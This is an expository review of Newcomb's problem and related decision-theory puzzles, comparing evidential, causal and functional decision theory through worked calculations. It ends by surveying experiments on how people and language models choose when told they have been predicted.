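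Correlation between agents' choices raises the stakes of Newcomb's problem under EDT but not under CDT. Suppose that N altruists face separate pairs of boxes and always choose alike, and that J is 0.8. Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing for each altruist is N × $799,000, since choosing one box is evidence that all of them do well. Under CDT, one-boxing still loses $1,000, because only what the agent causes counts. An altruist with a weight of 0.0001 on EDT should take both boxes if it is alone, but one box if there are at least 13 altruists. This calculation again treats dollars as comparable across theories, and it assumes that the agent cares about strangers' winnings as much as its own.

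### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, because one act dominates the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case without dominance, in which accuracy determines whether an agent who follows CDT makes or loses money. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

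A causal buyer treats the contents as fixed. Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box contains money. The buyer's credences that the first box is full and that the second is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to the buyer, for an expected profit of at least $0.50, and CDT recommends buying it. But the box that the buyer chooses contains money only if the seller was wrong. The average result of a purchase is

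3(1 − R) − 1 = 2 − 3R,

which is a loss when R is above 2/3. At an accuracy of 0.75 the buyer loses $0.25 on average.

EDT recommends buying when accuracy is below 2/3 and declining when it is above, so here too the theories start to disagree at a threshold. After paying, a causal buyer can treat its own choice as evidence, so it agrees with the seller about what the box is worth.

Different sums lower the threshold. A seller who is right slightly more than half the time can put slightly more than $2 in each box she expects the buyer to leave. With an accuracy of 0.51 and $2.02 in each such box, CDT still recommends buying, and the buyer loses about one cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are at least this predictable. They mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about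 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

This case avoids Lewis's reply to the taunt. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem could say that they never had a chance at the million, but the buyer here can keep the dollar by walking away. A causal theorist can still point out that people who walk away usually leave two full boxes behind, since the seller fills both when she expects no purchase, so by causal standards they are turning down a profit. Even so, a theory that tells people to accept a trade on which they know its followers lose money is harder to defend than one that merely fails to make them rich.

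Accuracy can change CDT's advice if the buyer has an earlier decision to make. Suppose that on Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that it will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday, CDT treats that future purchase like any other fact about the world, so the buyer expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20 to avoid it. The buyer has then lost $0.20 for certain, though it could have declined both offers for free. With accuracy R, the expected loss from Tuesday's sale is 3R − 2 dollars, so the buyer pays to cancel if R is above about 0.733.

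Evidential agents also sometimes abandon their plans, for example when the boxes are transparent, and Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this isn't always a fault. But an agent with transparent boxes sees the money between the two decisions, while in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could justify a change of view.

They consider several ways to repair CDT besides letting the buyer randomize. One is to recommend only acts that still look best once the agent knows it will perform them. Two-boxing passes this test in Newcomb's problem, but the buyer's three options all fail it, because a buyer who knows it will take one box would rather have the other, and one who knows it will decline would rather buy. Another repair has the buyer follow on Tuesday the plan it would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the certain loss of $0.20 but doesn't help a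 buyer who faces only the single sale. The most promising repair lets the buyer use a range of credences and judge each option by the credence least favourable to it. Under this rule the buyer keeps its dollar, because each box might well be empty, and in Newcomb's problem it still takes both boxes at every level of accuracy.

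## Predictors that simulate the agent, and agents that randomize

CDT's ordinary advice to take both boxes assumes the agent is sure that the predictor has already filled them. Neal argues that an almost perfect predictor would remove this certainty, because it would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and the simulated agent would also believe it was facing two boxes.

### Why near-perfect prediction might need a simulation

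Sorting people into finer categories improves prediction only up to a point. A predictor could record details as fine as the strengths of the connections between nerve cells, but soon no two people would share a category, and other people's past choices wouldn't help predict a new participant's. To use such details, the predictor would need to know how a brain turns them into a decision. Some people's choices may also depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks mid-calculation. Neal concludes that an accuracy such as 0.9999 would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts and surroundings.

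The predictor would scan the participant in the examination room, run the simulation faster than real time, and fill the boxes according to what the simulated participant chose. No current technology comes close to this. Classical physics would allow it in principle, but quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a physical state. A rougher copy might be good enough, but nobody yet knows. Neal guesses that one could create a conscious being very like the participant, but that for some participants it would often choose differently. A program on an ordinary digital computer would be far easier to copy and rerun than a person.

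Near-perfect accuracy may not require a simulation. Philosophers who have defended one answer in print for thirty years rarely change it, so a predictor who faced only such people could be right almost every time by reading their work. But each philosopher would know what they had published, and this knowledge would screen off their choice from the forecast. J would be zero for every participant despite the predictor's high accuracy, so the example doesn't meet Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem.

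### A causal reason to take one box

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed simulation of a participant is conscious and can't tell from its experience that it is a simulation. A participant who knows that the predictor uses such a simulation therefore can't tell whether they are real or simulated.

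The choice has different effects in the two cases. If the agent is real, taking one box instead of two costs the real participant K. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box makes the predictor put M in the opaque box, so the real participant gains M. Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that it cares equally about the real participant's winnings in both cases. According to CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is then

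sM − (1 − s)K,

which is positive when

s > K/(M + K).

At the standard stakes the threshold is 1/1,001, just under 0.001. The threshold is slightly higher, at K/M, for an agent who suspects that its choice fixes the contents of the box, because that agent gives up K by one-boxing even if its suspicion is correct. A simulated agent has no transparent box to give up.

With one real participant and one simulation, Neal sets s at 1/2. CDT then favours one-boxing by $499,500, whatever the predictor's accuracy. EDT favours it by R(M − K), which is close to $999,000 for a near-perfect predictor. EDT's figure is higher because one-boxing is also evidence that the other version of the agent one-boxes. If R were 1/2, neither version's choice would be evidence about the other's, and both theories would favour one-boxing by $499,500, so EDT no longer has an accuracy threshold either.

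Neal considers only participants who know that the predictor uses a simulation, but suspecting it could be enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing. If an agent has credence z that the predictor ran one simulation, and splits that credence equally between being the simulation and being real, then s, its credence that it is the simulation, is z/2. CDT then recommends one-boxing if z is above about 0.002. If M is only ten times K, this threshold rises to about 0.18.

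Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson both published versions of this idea about twenty years ago. Neal finds it strange that other authors have described prediction by simulation without noticing the problem it creates. In his argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, Lewis did not consider that he might be the replica.

The argument depends on whether simulations are conscious and what they care about. If a simulation could not be conscious, an agent could infer from its own experience that it was real. Then s would be zero, and CDT would recommend two boxes as usual. If simulations were conscious but cared only about themselves, their choices wouldn't matter to them, since the predictor would presumably end the simulation soon afterwards. The agent should then choose as if it were real, and the two theories would disagree again.

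Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation not to care about someone whose thoughts are almost identical to its own. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and anyone who cared only about their present self would have no reason to care about their own future. This second argument is less convincing. People may care about their future selves because those selves will develop out of their present ones, and the real participant does not develop out of the simulation.

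But the simulation doesn't have to care very much. If it values each dollar the real participant wins at a fraction v of what it would value a dollar of its own, CDT recommends one-boxing when

svM > (1 − s)K.

With s at 1/2 and the standard stakes, v need only exceed 0.001. Many people care that much about strangers.

A more serious objection is that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. The original problem requires the agent to be sure that it is choosing after the predictor has filled the boxes, and here the agent thinks there is an even chance that its choice determines what goes into them. Neal accepts that one could rule the case out for this reason, but says that no Newcomb problem with a near-perfect predictor would then be possible. If the case counts, EDT and CDT give the same advice. Either way, he argues, the strong intuition for one-boxing at very high accuracy doesn't support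 EDT over CDT.

That is a good reply to anyone whose case for EDT rests on near-perfect predictors. It is weaker against evidential theorists who would also one-box at an accuracy of 0.9, because a predictor doesn't need to simulate the agent to be that accurate. Against them, Neal has to rely on his other arguments for taking both boxes.

### Several simulations and a random choice

A predictor that can't measure a brain exactly might run several simulations, with random variations to represent what it doesn't know, and predict the majority choice. Neal works through a case with three simulations, in which the participants know the method and can randomize. He finds that their best strategy is to randomize between taking one box and taking two.

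Suppose that the real participant and all three simulations take one box with probability p. The predictor fills the opaque box if at least two simulations take one box, which has probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The real participant's expected winnings are qM + (1 − p)K. They are highest when

6p(1 − p) = K/M,

which at the standard stakes gives a p of about 0.99983.

Occasionally taking both boxes raises the agent's expected winnings because a single two-boxing simulation can't change the majority. If each version of the agent takes both boxes with a small probability e, the real participant gains eK on average. The chance that two or more simulations take both boxes is only about 3e², so the expected loss is about 3e²M, which is smaller than the gain when e is small enough. The best e is about 1 in 6,000, which improves on always taking one box by eight cents. With prizes of $10,000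 and $1,000, the best e is about 0.017 and the improvement is about $8.43.

The agent reaches the same odds from its own point of view. It has a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations, and its choice then matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs it K. One-boxing is therefore better by

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p)M − K/4.

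This is zero at exactly the odds that maximize the winnings, so the agent has no reason to regret whichever choice it randomly makes. EDT and CDT agree here because Neal assumes that the agent's odds are evidence about what the other versions do, but that the outcome of its randomizing is not.

Neal points out that this solution is stable, because two-boxing would look better if p were slightly higher and one-boxing would look better if it were slightly lower. His formula also has a much worse stable solution, at p = 0. An agent who is sure that all its other versions take both boxes can't change the majority, so it should take both too, and the real participant leaves with $1,000. CDT's advice therefore depends on what the agent expects its other versions to do. An evidential agent that treats its choice of odds as evidence about theirs will prefer the better solution.

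### Randomizing against an ordinary predictor

Agents can also randomize when there is no simulation. Nozick excluded this in his 1969 paper by adding a rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. Neal calls this rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

Nozick's rule does, however, prevent agents from gaining by randomizing. Suppose that, without the rule, the predictor can tell the probability that an agent will one-box, but not how the randomizing will turn out, and fills the box whenever that probability is above 1/2. An agent who one-boxes with a probability just above 1/2 will always get the million and will collect the extra $1,000 almost half the time. Its average is almost $1,000,500, which beats one-boxing for certain. Under Nozick's rule, an agent whom the predictor expects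 to randomize can win at most $1,000, so an agent following EDT has to choose between the two definite acts.

Randomizing also separates the population's hit rates from the agent's own credences. Neal imagines that half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly, and forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Among 1,000 people, the results would be:

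| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 400 | 100 |
| Took both boxes | 100 | 400 |

Both hit rates are 0.8, so J is 0.6. But an agent who has settled on a 0.8 chance of taking one box already knows that the opaque box is full. The forecast will be right if the agent takes one box and wrong if it takes both. For this agent, J is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so under EDT it should take both boxes however its randomizing turns out.

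Neal suggests a weaker condition for such cases. Before the agent knows which act it will perform, its credence that the forecast is correct need only equal R. This agent meets the condition, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. But the condition concerns overall accuracy, which isn't enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

The evidence comes from the agent's choice of odds. Choosing a 0.8 chance of one-boxing is worth $1,000,200 on average, and choosing a 0.2 chance is worth $800. EDT therefore recommends the higher chance, but once the agent has chosen it, EDT recommends two-boxing. An agent that expects to follow the second recommendation can't honestly say its chance of one-boxing is 0.8.

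Aaronson's version, as Neal reports it, lets the predictor respond to the odds in proportion. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The agent's expected winnings are

pM + (1 − p)K,

which rise with p as long as M is greater than K. EDT therefore recommends a p of 1. CDT treats the chance of a full box as fixed and recommends a p of 0, so the theories disagree as before.

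In this version, the predictor's forecasts can look poor even though it knows the odds exactly. They match the agent's choices with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8 and 0.5 when p is 0.5. If everyone tossed a fair coin, J calculated from the record would be zero. EDT would still recommend p = 1 to an agent who knew how the predictor worked, because a higher p would make a full box more likely.

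### Predictors that read a policy

In reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each act. A predictor that reads the policy responds to these probabilities and not to the act that the agent then draws. Aryal and colleagues use an imperfect predictor of this kind. It forecasts one-boxing with probability

p(2R − 1) + (1 − R),

where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. In effect, the predictor draws its forecast from the agent's own odds in a share 2R − 1 of cases and tosses a coin in the rest. With R at 1, it is Aaronson's predictor.

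The expected payoff of a policy is the chance of a full box times M, plus the chance of two-boxing times K. This comes to

(1 − R)M + K + p[(2R − 1)M − K].

If the bracket is positive, the best p is 1, and if it is negative, the best p is 0. So one-boxing is the best policy when 2R − 1 is greater than K/M. With the experiment's sums of $10 and $1, the threshold for R is the 0.55 mentioned earlier. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50 on average. At any other accuracy, randomizing earns less on average than the better of the two definite policies.

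This is the same threshold as EDT's for equal hit rates. Changing p from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a full box by 2R − 1, which is J. But EDT gives this advice only to an agent choosing its policy. If an agent knows that its policy is to one-box half the time, the act it draws gives it no further evidence about the forecast, so EDT then recommends two-boxing.

The agent in the experiment used infra-Bayesianism, a method for making decisions under uncertainty that probabilities can't express. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses, finds each policy's worst expected result across them, and picks the policy for which that result is best. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each predictor accuracy tested. But Aryal and colleagues had already given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and worst-case reasoning seems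 to have played no real part.

Aryal and colleagues say that a causal agent would do worse because it would two-box. That is true if the agent chooses an act after the predictor has read its policy. But in their simulation, the agent picks a policy and then hands it to the environment, so this choice causes the forecast. A causal agent who knew this would also pick one-boxing when accuracy is above 0.55, just as it would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examined it. Aryal and colleagues also say that EDT one-boxes for the wrong reason because it misrepresents the causal structure. The Newcomb experiment can't support that claim, because an evidential agent choosing a policy would make the same choice as their agent at every accuracy.

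A policy-reading predictor creates trouble for programs that learn the value of each act separately. Aryal and colleagues cite earlier work by James Bell and others showing that such learners can settle only on policies that still look best once adopted. Here, under any fixed policy, the chance of a full box is the same whichever act the agent draws, so two-boxing earns $1 more on average. A learner that compares the acts under its current policy therefore shifts towards two-boxing, and the predictor fills the box less and less often. At an accuracy of 0.9, the learner ends up earning $2 a round when it could have earned $9.

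### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends one-boxing against predictors that run or read the agent's way of deciding, but it does not rely on the choice as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares developed the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). As *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) explains it, an agent should ask which output of its decision function would have the best outcome, rather than which physical act would. A decision function is the procedure that turns what the agent knows and wants into a choice, and more than one physical system can carry it out.

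Suppose the predictor runs the agent's function and correctly reproduces its output with probability R. A different output would change both the forecast and the act, so FDT compares the same two averages as EDT and has the same threshold accuracy. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player can take the place of the predictor. According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), players who all know that they follow FDT would cooperate even in a single round.

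FDT does not require the agent to wonder whether it is a simulation, or the simulation to be conscious. But according to the online discussion *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, many functional decision theorists defend one-boxing by saying that the agent might be the simulation.

EDT and FDT can give different advice when the predictor's success doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. FDT would recommend two-boxing against the earlier predictor that relied on age and sex, while EDT could still recommend one-boxing to an agent who didn't know how the predictor used those traits. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that FDT fails to one-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing is supposed to be one of its attractions. A functional decision theorist could accept two-boxing against predictors that use only age and sex, but would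 then have to say, for every other predictor, how much of J comes from the agent's decision function.

That requires an account of what would be different if the function had another output. Some models provide such an account for ordinary causes. Sjölander represents an intervention on an act by deleting the equation that determines the act and substituting a fixed value for the act in the other equations. But what a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's function returns "both boxes", supposing that it returns "one box" is like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13, and it isn't clear what else would have to change.

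Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged the difficulty, calling it "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory" but technical rather than philosophical. The LessWrong author jessicata (2026) quotes this description in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* and argues that the problem is philosophical as well as hard. In jessicata's view, the counterfactuals that FDT needs do not exist, so the theory is ill-defined and no one can adequately formalize it. The criticism covers only the specific 2017 proposal, not related theories such as a version of EDT that treats the output of a computation as evidence. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, also treats the missing account of reasoning from impossible suppositions as a challenge for FDT.

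To get round the problem, *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define what it means to intervene on a function's output, while *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sets the counterfactuals aside and leaves open when two algorithms count as the same.

The objection is weak when a predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program. A designer can work out what agents with one-boxing and two-boxing programs would each win without supposing anything impossible, much as Aryal and colleagues compare policies. The objection is stronger when a predictor reasons about the agent in another way, for instance by studying its past choices or interviewing its friends. An evidential agent can estimate J for such a predictor from a suitable record of its forecasts. A functional agent needs to know how much the forecast depends on its decision function, and FDT currently has no general method for working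 that out.

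## What people and language models choose when told they have been predicted

EDT's advice, unlike CDT's, depends on how accurate a person believes the predictor to be, so people's choices might show which theory they follow. Experimenters have studied these choices, sometimes telling participants the predictor's accuracy and sometimes leaving them to judge it themselves.

### Choices at a stated accuracy

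Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, put their Newcomb problem to 40 people at the end of a session of Prisoner's Dilemma games. The program described earlier had supposedly left 250 points in the opaque box for 92% of one-boxers and 17% of two-boxers, and the other box held 20 points. For anyone who believed this, the evidential values are:

V(one box) = 0.92 × 250 = 230 points

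V(both boxes) = 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points

EDT recommends taking one box, and 26 of the 40 participants (65%) did. Shafir and Tversky suspected that they did so because of what the paper calls quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence the outcome, without believing that it can. They suspected the same cause in the Prisoner's Dilemma games, where some players cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move, although they would have defected after learning either move. Followers of EDT also take one box, so the 65% could include both kinds of people.

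Neal argues that the experiment did not pose a true Newcomb problem. Some of his reasons matter little for EDT. He objects that the two hit rates, 92% and 83%, were unequal, but EDT's advice depends only on their sum. He also objects that the program did not exist, but participants seem to have believed in it.

Neal's other reasons are more serious. The final problem was worth only about a dollar, so participants may have cared about something besides the money, and they had little incentive to question the advertised figures. They probably didn't deliberate for long either, since the whole session, including dozens of earlier questions, took about 40 minutes. Neal also finds too little information to tell whether they had good reason to think the figures applied to them personally.

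Two later experiments suggest that the rate of one-boxing can vary widely even when the stated accuracy stays the same. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine that has made 2 million predictions without a mistake has already predicted whether they will accept, and has paid $1 million into their bank account if it predicted they would refuse. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing. In the first experiment 84 of 99 people refused (85%), but in the second only 31 of 92 did (34%).

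The researchers had changed three things since the first experiment. They added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about contestants before the show and bases its prediction on that, which makes it harder to think that the choice affects the past. They asked comprehension questions about what happens when the machine is wrong, where the first experiment had asked only about correct predictions. They also recruited people through a different website. The researchers think the extra questions mattered most, because they draw attention to the fact that the money is already either in the account or not. That is plausible, but all three changes were made at once, so the results can't show which one mattered. Both samples also exclude about 71% of the people recruited, who failed attention or comprehension checks.

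The advertised record and the sums were the same both times, so EDT's condition can't explain the drop from 85% to 34% unless the changes also affected how much people trusted the record. The researchers suggest that one-boxers tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal link. If so, some of them may be closer to CDT than to EDT. At these stakes, CDT also recommends that people refuse the $1,000 if they think there is more than a 0.1% chance that their choice determines whether the million is there.

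The two-boxers don't fit the philosophers' picture very well either. Participants imagined waking up unable to remember what they had chosen, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Causal theorists usually grant that learning they had refused the $1,000 would be better news, since they would then probably be rich. Yet 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000.

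### Choices when nobody states the accuracy

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online studies with 1,305 participants. They told participants that an AI system had predicted their choice but did not say how accurate it was. In fact, no AI system had made a prediction. In the studies with real boxes, Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 if the supposed prediction was one-boxing and nothing if it was two-boxing.

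Study 1 compared this story with one in which a random wheel determined the contents. Study 2 used a random generator instead of the wheel, and had some participants interact with the system first. In the AI version, they exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that was instructed to end by saying it knew what they would do next.

| | One-boxing with an AI forecast | One-boxing in the comparison group |
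|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 41.0% | 26.0% (random wheel) |
| Study 2 (601 people), no interaction | 45.0% | 15.3% (random generator) |
| Study 2, after interaction | 42.0% | 15.3% (random generator) |
| Study 3 (303 people), imagined scenarios | 26.7% | 10.6% (no prediction) |

When a random device fills the box, J is zero and both theories recommend taking both boxes. The 15% to 26% who still took one may have misunderstood the task or chosen on a whim, so not all of the 41% to 45% should be counted as evidential reasoners. Still, in Studies 1 and 2 combined, the AI story multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Chatting with the supposed predictor beforehand made no significant difference.

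Study 3 used everyday versions of the problem. In one, a company has interviewed a job candidate and will make an offer only if it has predicted that the candidate won't interview elsewhere. The decision is final, but the candidate doesn't know it yet. A second company now offers an interview, and declining it corresponds to one-boxing. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI, with 36.6% of choices corresponding to one-boxing, so the effect doesn't depend on the predictor being an AI.

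Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing cost participants between 10.7% and 42.9% of their earnings. The lower figure assumes that the AI always predicts one-boxing, so two-boxers get $4 and one-boxers get $3. The higher figure assumes that it always predicts two-boxing, so two-boxers get $1 and one-boxers get nothing. Both figures assume that the prediction doesn't vary with the participant's choice. If the AI had predicted each group's choices correctly more than two-thirds of the time, one-boxers would have earned more than two-boxers.

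### Whether one-boxers were following EDT

Two-thirds is also the accuracy above which EDT recommends taking only Box B here, since the stake ratio is 1/3. After choosing but before seeing what was in Box B, participants in Study 2 estimated how often the system would match their choice if they played 100 times. The average estimate was 62.1% for the AI without interaction, 62.9% for the AI with interaction, and close to 50% for the random generator.

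At an accuracy of 0.62, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes to someone with the average belief, yet more than 40% of participants took only one.

The average alone doesn't show that participants departed from EDT. If 43% of them had put the accuracy at 80% and the rest had put it at 49%, the average would still be about 62%, and EDT would recommend one box to exactly the 43% who trusted the predictor. But one-boxers would then report much higher estimates than two-boxers. Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between the two groups' estimates, although the difference was closer to significance without interaction (p = 0.080) than with it (p = 0.634). This is better evidence than the average that people weren't simply comparing their estimate with the threshold.

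The survey also collected only one of the two estimates needed to check whether a participant followed EDT. Participants estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had made, so one-boxers estimated only a and two-boxers only b. A one-boxer who put a at 0.62 would still be following EDT if they thought that b was above about 0.71.

Naito and Shirado fitted several models of choice to these data. The causal model predicts the same amount of one-boxing with an AI as with a random generator, because two-boxing is always worth $1 more, so it can't explain the gap between 15% and 45%. The evidential model uses each participant's estimate of the predictor's accuracy and treats choices as partly random, so it predicts more one-boxing as the estimate rises toward two-thirds. It fits the data better than the causal model. A mixture of the two fits best, though only slightly better than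 the evidential model alone.

The mixture gives evidential reasoning a weight of 0.68 for the AI and 0.44 for the random generator, but the estimates are so imprecise that the probability that the weights really differ is only about 83%. Naito and Shirado acknowledge that this isn't decisive. The data support the claim that a supposed AI forecast makes people one-box more, but they give much weaker support to the claim that it does so by making people reason evidentially. Much of the evidential model's success may come from the contrast between the AI and the random generator, and any other difference between those conditions could produce the same contrast.

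Some participants' explanations sound evidential. One wrote that the only way to get the most money from an accurate AI was to commit fully to Box B. But others said they took one box to do the opposite of what the AI expected. This makes no sense on either theory, because an AI that expected them to take both boxes would have left Box B empty.

### Forecasts that change the choices they forecast

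In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's forecast after each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for 100 of them and two-boxing for the other 101. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, as more people made the choice predicted for them.

The increase in two-boxing came from the group whose box was always empty, where one-boxing fell to 30.6% by the final round. One-boxing stayed roughly constant in the other group, whose box always held $3. Those who kept taking one box there found the $3 every time and never saw that two-boxers found it too. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%.

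Even the 30.6% rate was about twice the rate for the random generator in Study 2. Naito and Shirado take this as a sign that the AI still influenced participants after its repeated failures. The comparison is imperfect because participants in Study 2 played only once and Study 4 had no random condition.

The reported percentages imply roughly these results for the last round:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
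|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 49 | 31 |
| Took both boxes | 51 | 70 |

Someone who saw only this table would calculate hit rates of about 0.61 and 0.58, and a J of 0.19. But for every participant, Box B would have held the same amount whatever they chose. The forecasts became associated with the choices because people learned from earlier rounds, not because the AI had detected anything about them. Mistaking this association for predictive accuracy would be harmless at these stakes, since 0.19 is below the one-boxing threshold of 1/3. But if Box B could have held $10, the table would seem to show that EDT recommends one-boxing.

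Announcing an accuracy can also change behaviour, so Neal requires the advertised figure to remain true among people who have heard it. Suppose that, with boxes of $1 and $3, 300 of every 1,000 people always take one box and 400 always take both. The other 300 follow EDT and take one box only if they hear that the accuracy is above two-thirds. A predictor that studies all 1,000 before announcing anything might correctly identify 300 one-boxers and 700 two-boxers. If it then advertises its perfect record, the 300 followers of EDT switch to one box. Its old forecasts now correctly identify only 300 of the 600 one-boxers, so a has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

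The predictor could recover by adjusting the advertised accuracy, as described earlier, until it holds among people who have heard it. Neal thinks Shafir and Tversky might have used this procedure to find a rule whose advertised accuracy was true and well above one half.

### What language models choose

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors provided a starting point for work on language models with a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. The set, now called DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test whether a model understands decision theory and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 ask about its attitudes, such as whether it would recommend one-boxing.

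The forum post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* summarises the main finding of 2024, that models that did better on the questions with correct answers and on general tests of ability were also more likely to one-box. Anthropic later reported a similar link between ability and attitudes favourable to EDT in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 (quoted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026).

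A model's score on the attitude questions is only a rough guide to whether it follows EDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives the example of an assistant who notices that a colleague's program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but it could just as well reflect a view about when assistants have a duty to speak up. Emery Cooper found 16 such mixed questions among those on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Another 13 were clearer disagreements, where EDT and FDT recommend the same answer and the model did not fully endorse it.

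In informal tests, nearly all major language models have chosen one box in Newcomb's problem itself. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported this in June 2025. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* found the same answer in seven newer models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max) and American ones (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5). These answers are weak evidence about how the models reason, because the models' training text contains many arguments about the problem, and a model can repeat a popular answer without applying any theory.

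In the 2026 test, the models were also asked whether they would still take only the opaque box if it could hold just $1,001 instead of $1 million. The stake ratio is then 1,000/1,001, so EDT recommends one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 0.9995. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini stayed with one, although Gemini became much less confident. Qwen declined to give a personal answer when asked again.

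The prompt didn't state the predictor's accuracy, so a model that assumed a perfect predictor could consistently stay with one box. But Grok and DeepSeek both calculated that one-boxing was worth about $990 and two-boxing about $1,010, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.99. DeepSeek then took both boxes and Grok took one. The post's author calls Grok's answer more principled, but EDT, FDT and CDT would all recommend two boxes on those figures. The test consisted of a few conversations with each model, and the author warns that small changes in wording altered the confidence the models reported.

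No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given language models Newcomb's problem at a range of stated accuracies. Such a study could use boxes of $1 and $3, vary the stated accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and test whether models switch from taking both boxes to taking one at two-thirds, as EDT recommends, or always take both, as CDT recommends.

The nearest substitute for a direct test uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. When the payoffs changed, the models' choices generally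 shifted in the direction expected of agents who treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's.

The other three models did not follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its explanations it tended to treat the other player's decision as independent of its own, as CDT does. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples when the similarity was 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero as the similarity rose further. Neither CDT nor EDT recommends cooperating with a fairly similar player and defecting against an exact match.

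A similarity score is also harder to interpret than a predictor's accuracy. Some models read it as the probability that the other player will make the same choice. Under the textbook payoffs given earlier, EDT would then recommend cooperating above 5/7, or about 71%. But most of the explanations that covered what happens the rest of the time assumed that the other player would defect, whatever the model did. Cooperating is then worth 3b points, where b is the similarity, and defecting is worth 1 point, so the threshold falls to 1/3. Two models could therefore both follow EDT and still switch from defecting to cooperating at very different scores.

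Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were pure noise. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described the same measure as a difference between the players. Like the people in the game-show experiments, these models responded to details of presentation that shouldn't matter to EDT unless they change the agent's beliefs.

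Training can also shift these tendencies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Kimi K2.6 came to favour causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a twin. Defecting earns more than cooperating as long as the twin's behaviour stays fixed, so this resembles the earlier case of a program that learns the value of each act separately and drifts towards two-boxing.

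## How well an AI system's behaviour can be forecast

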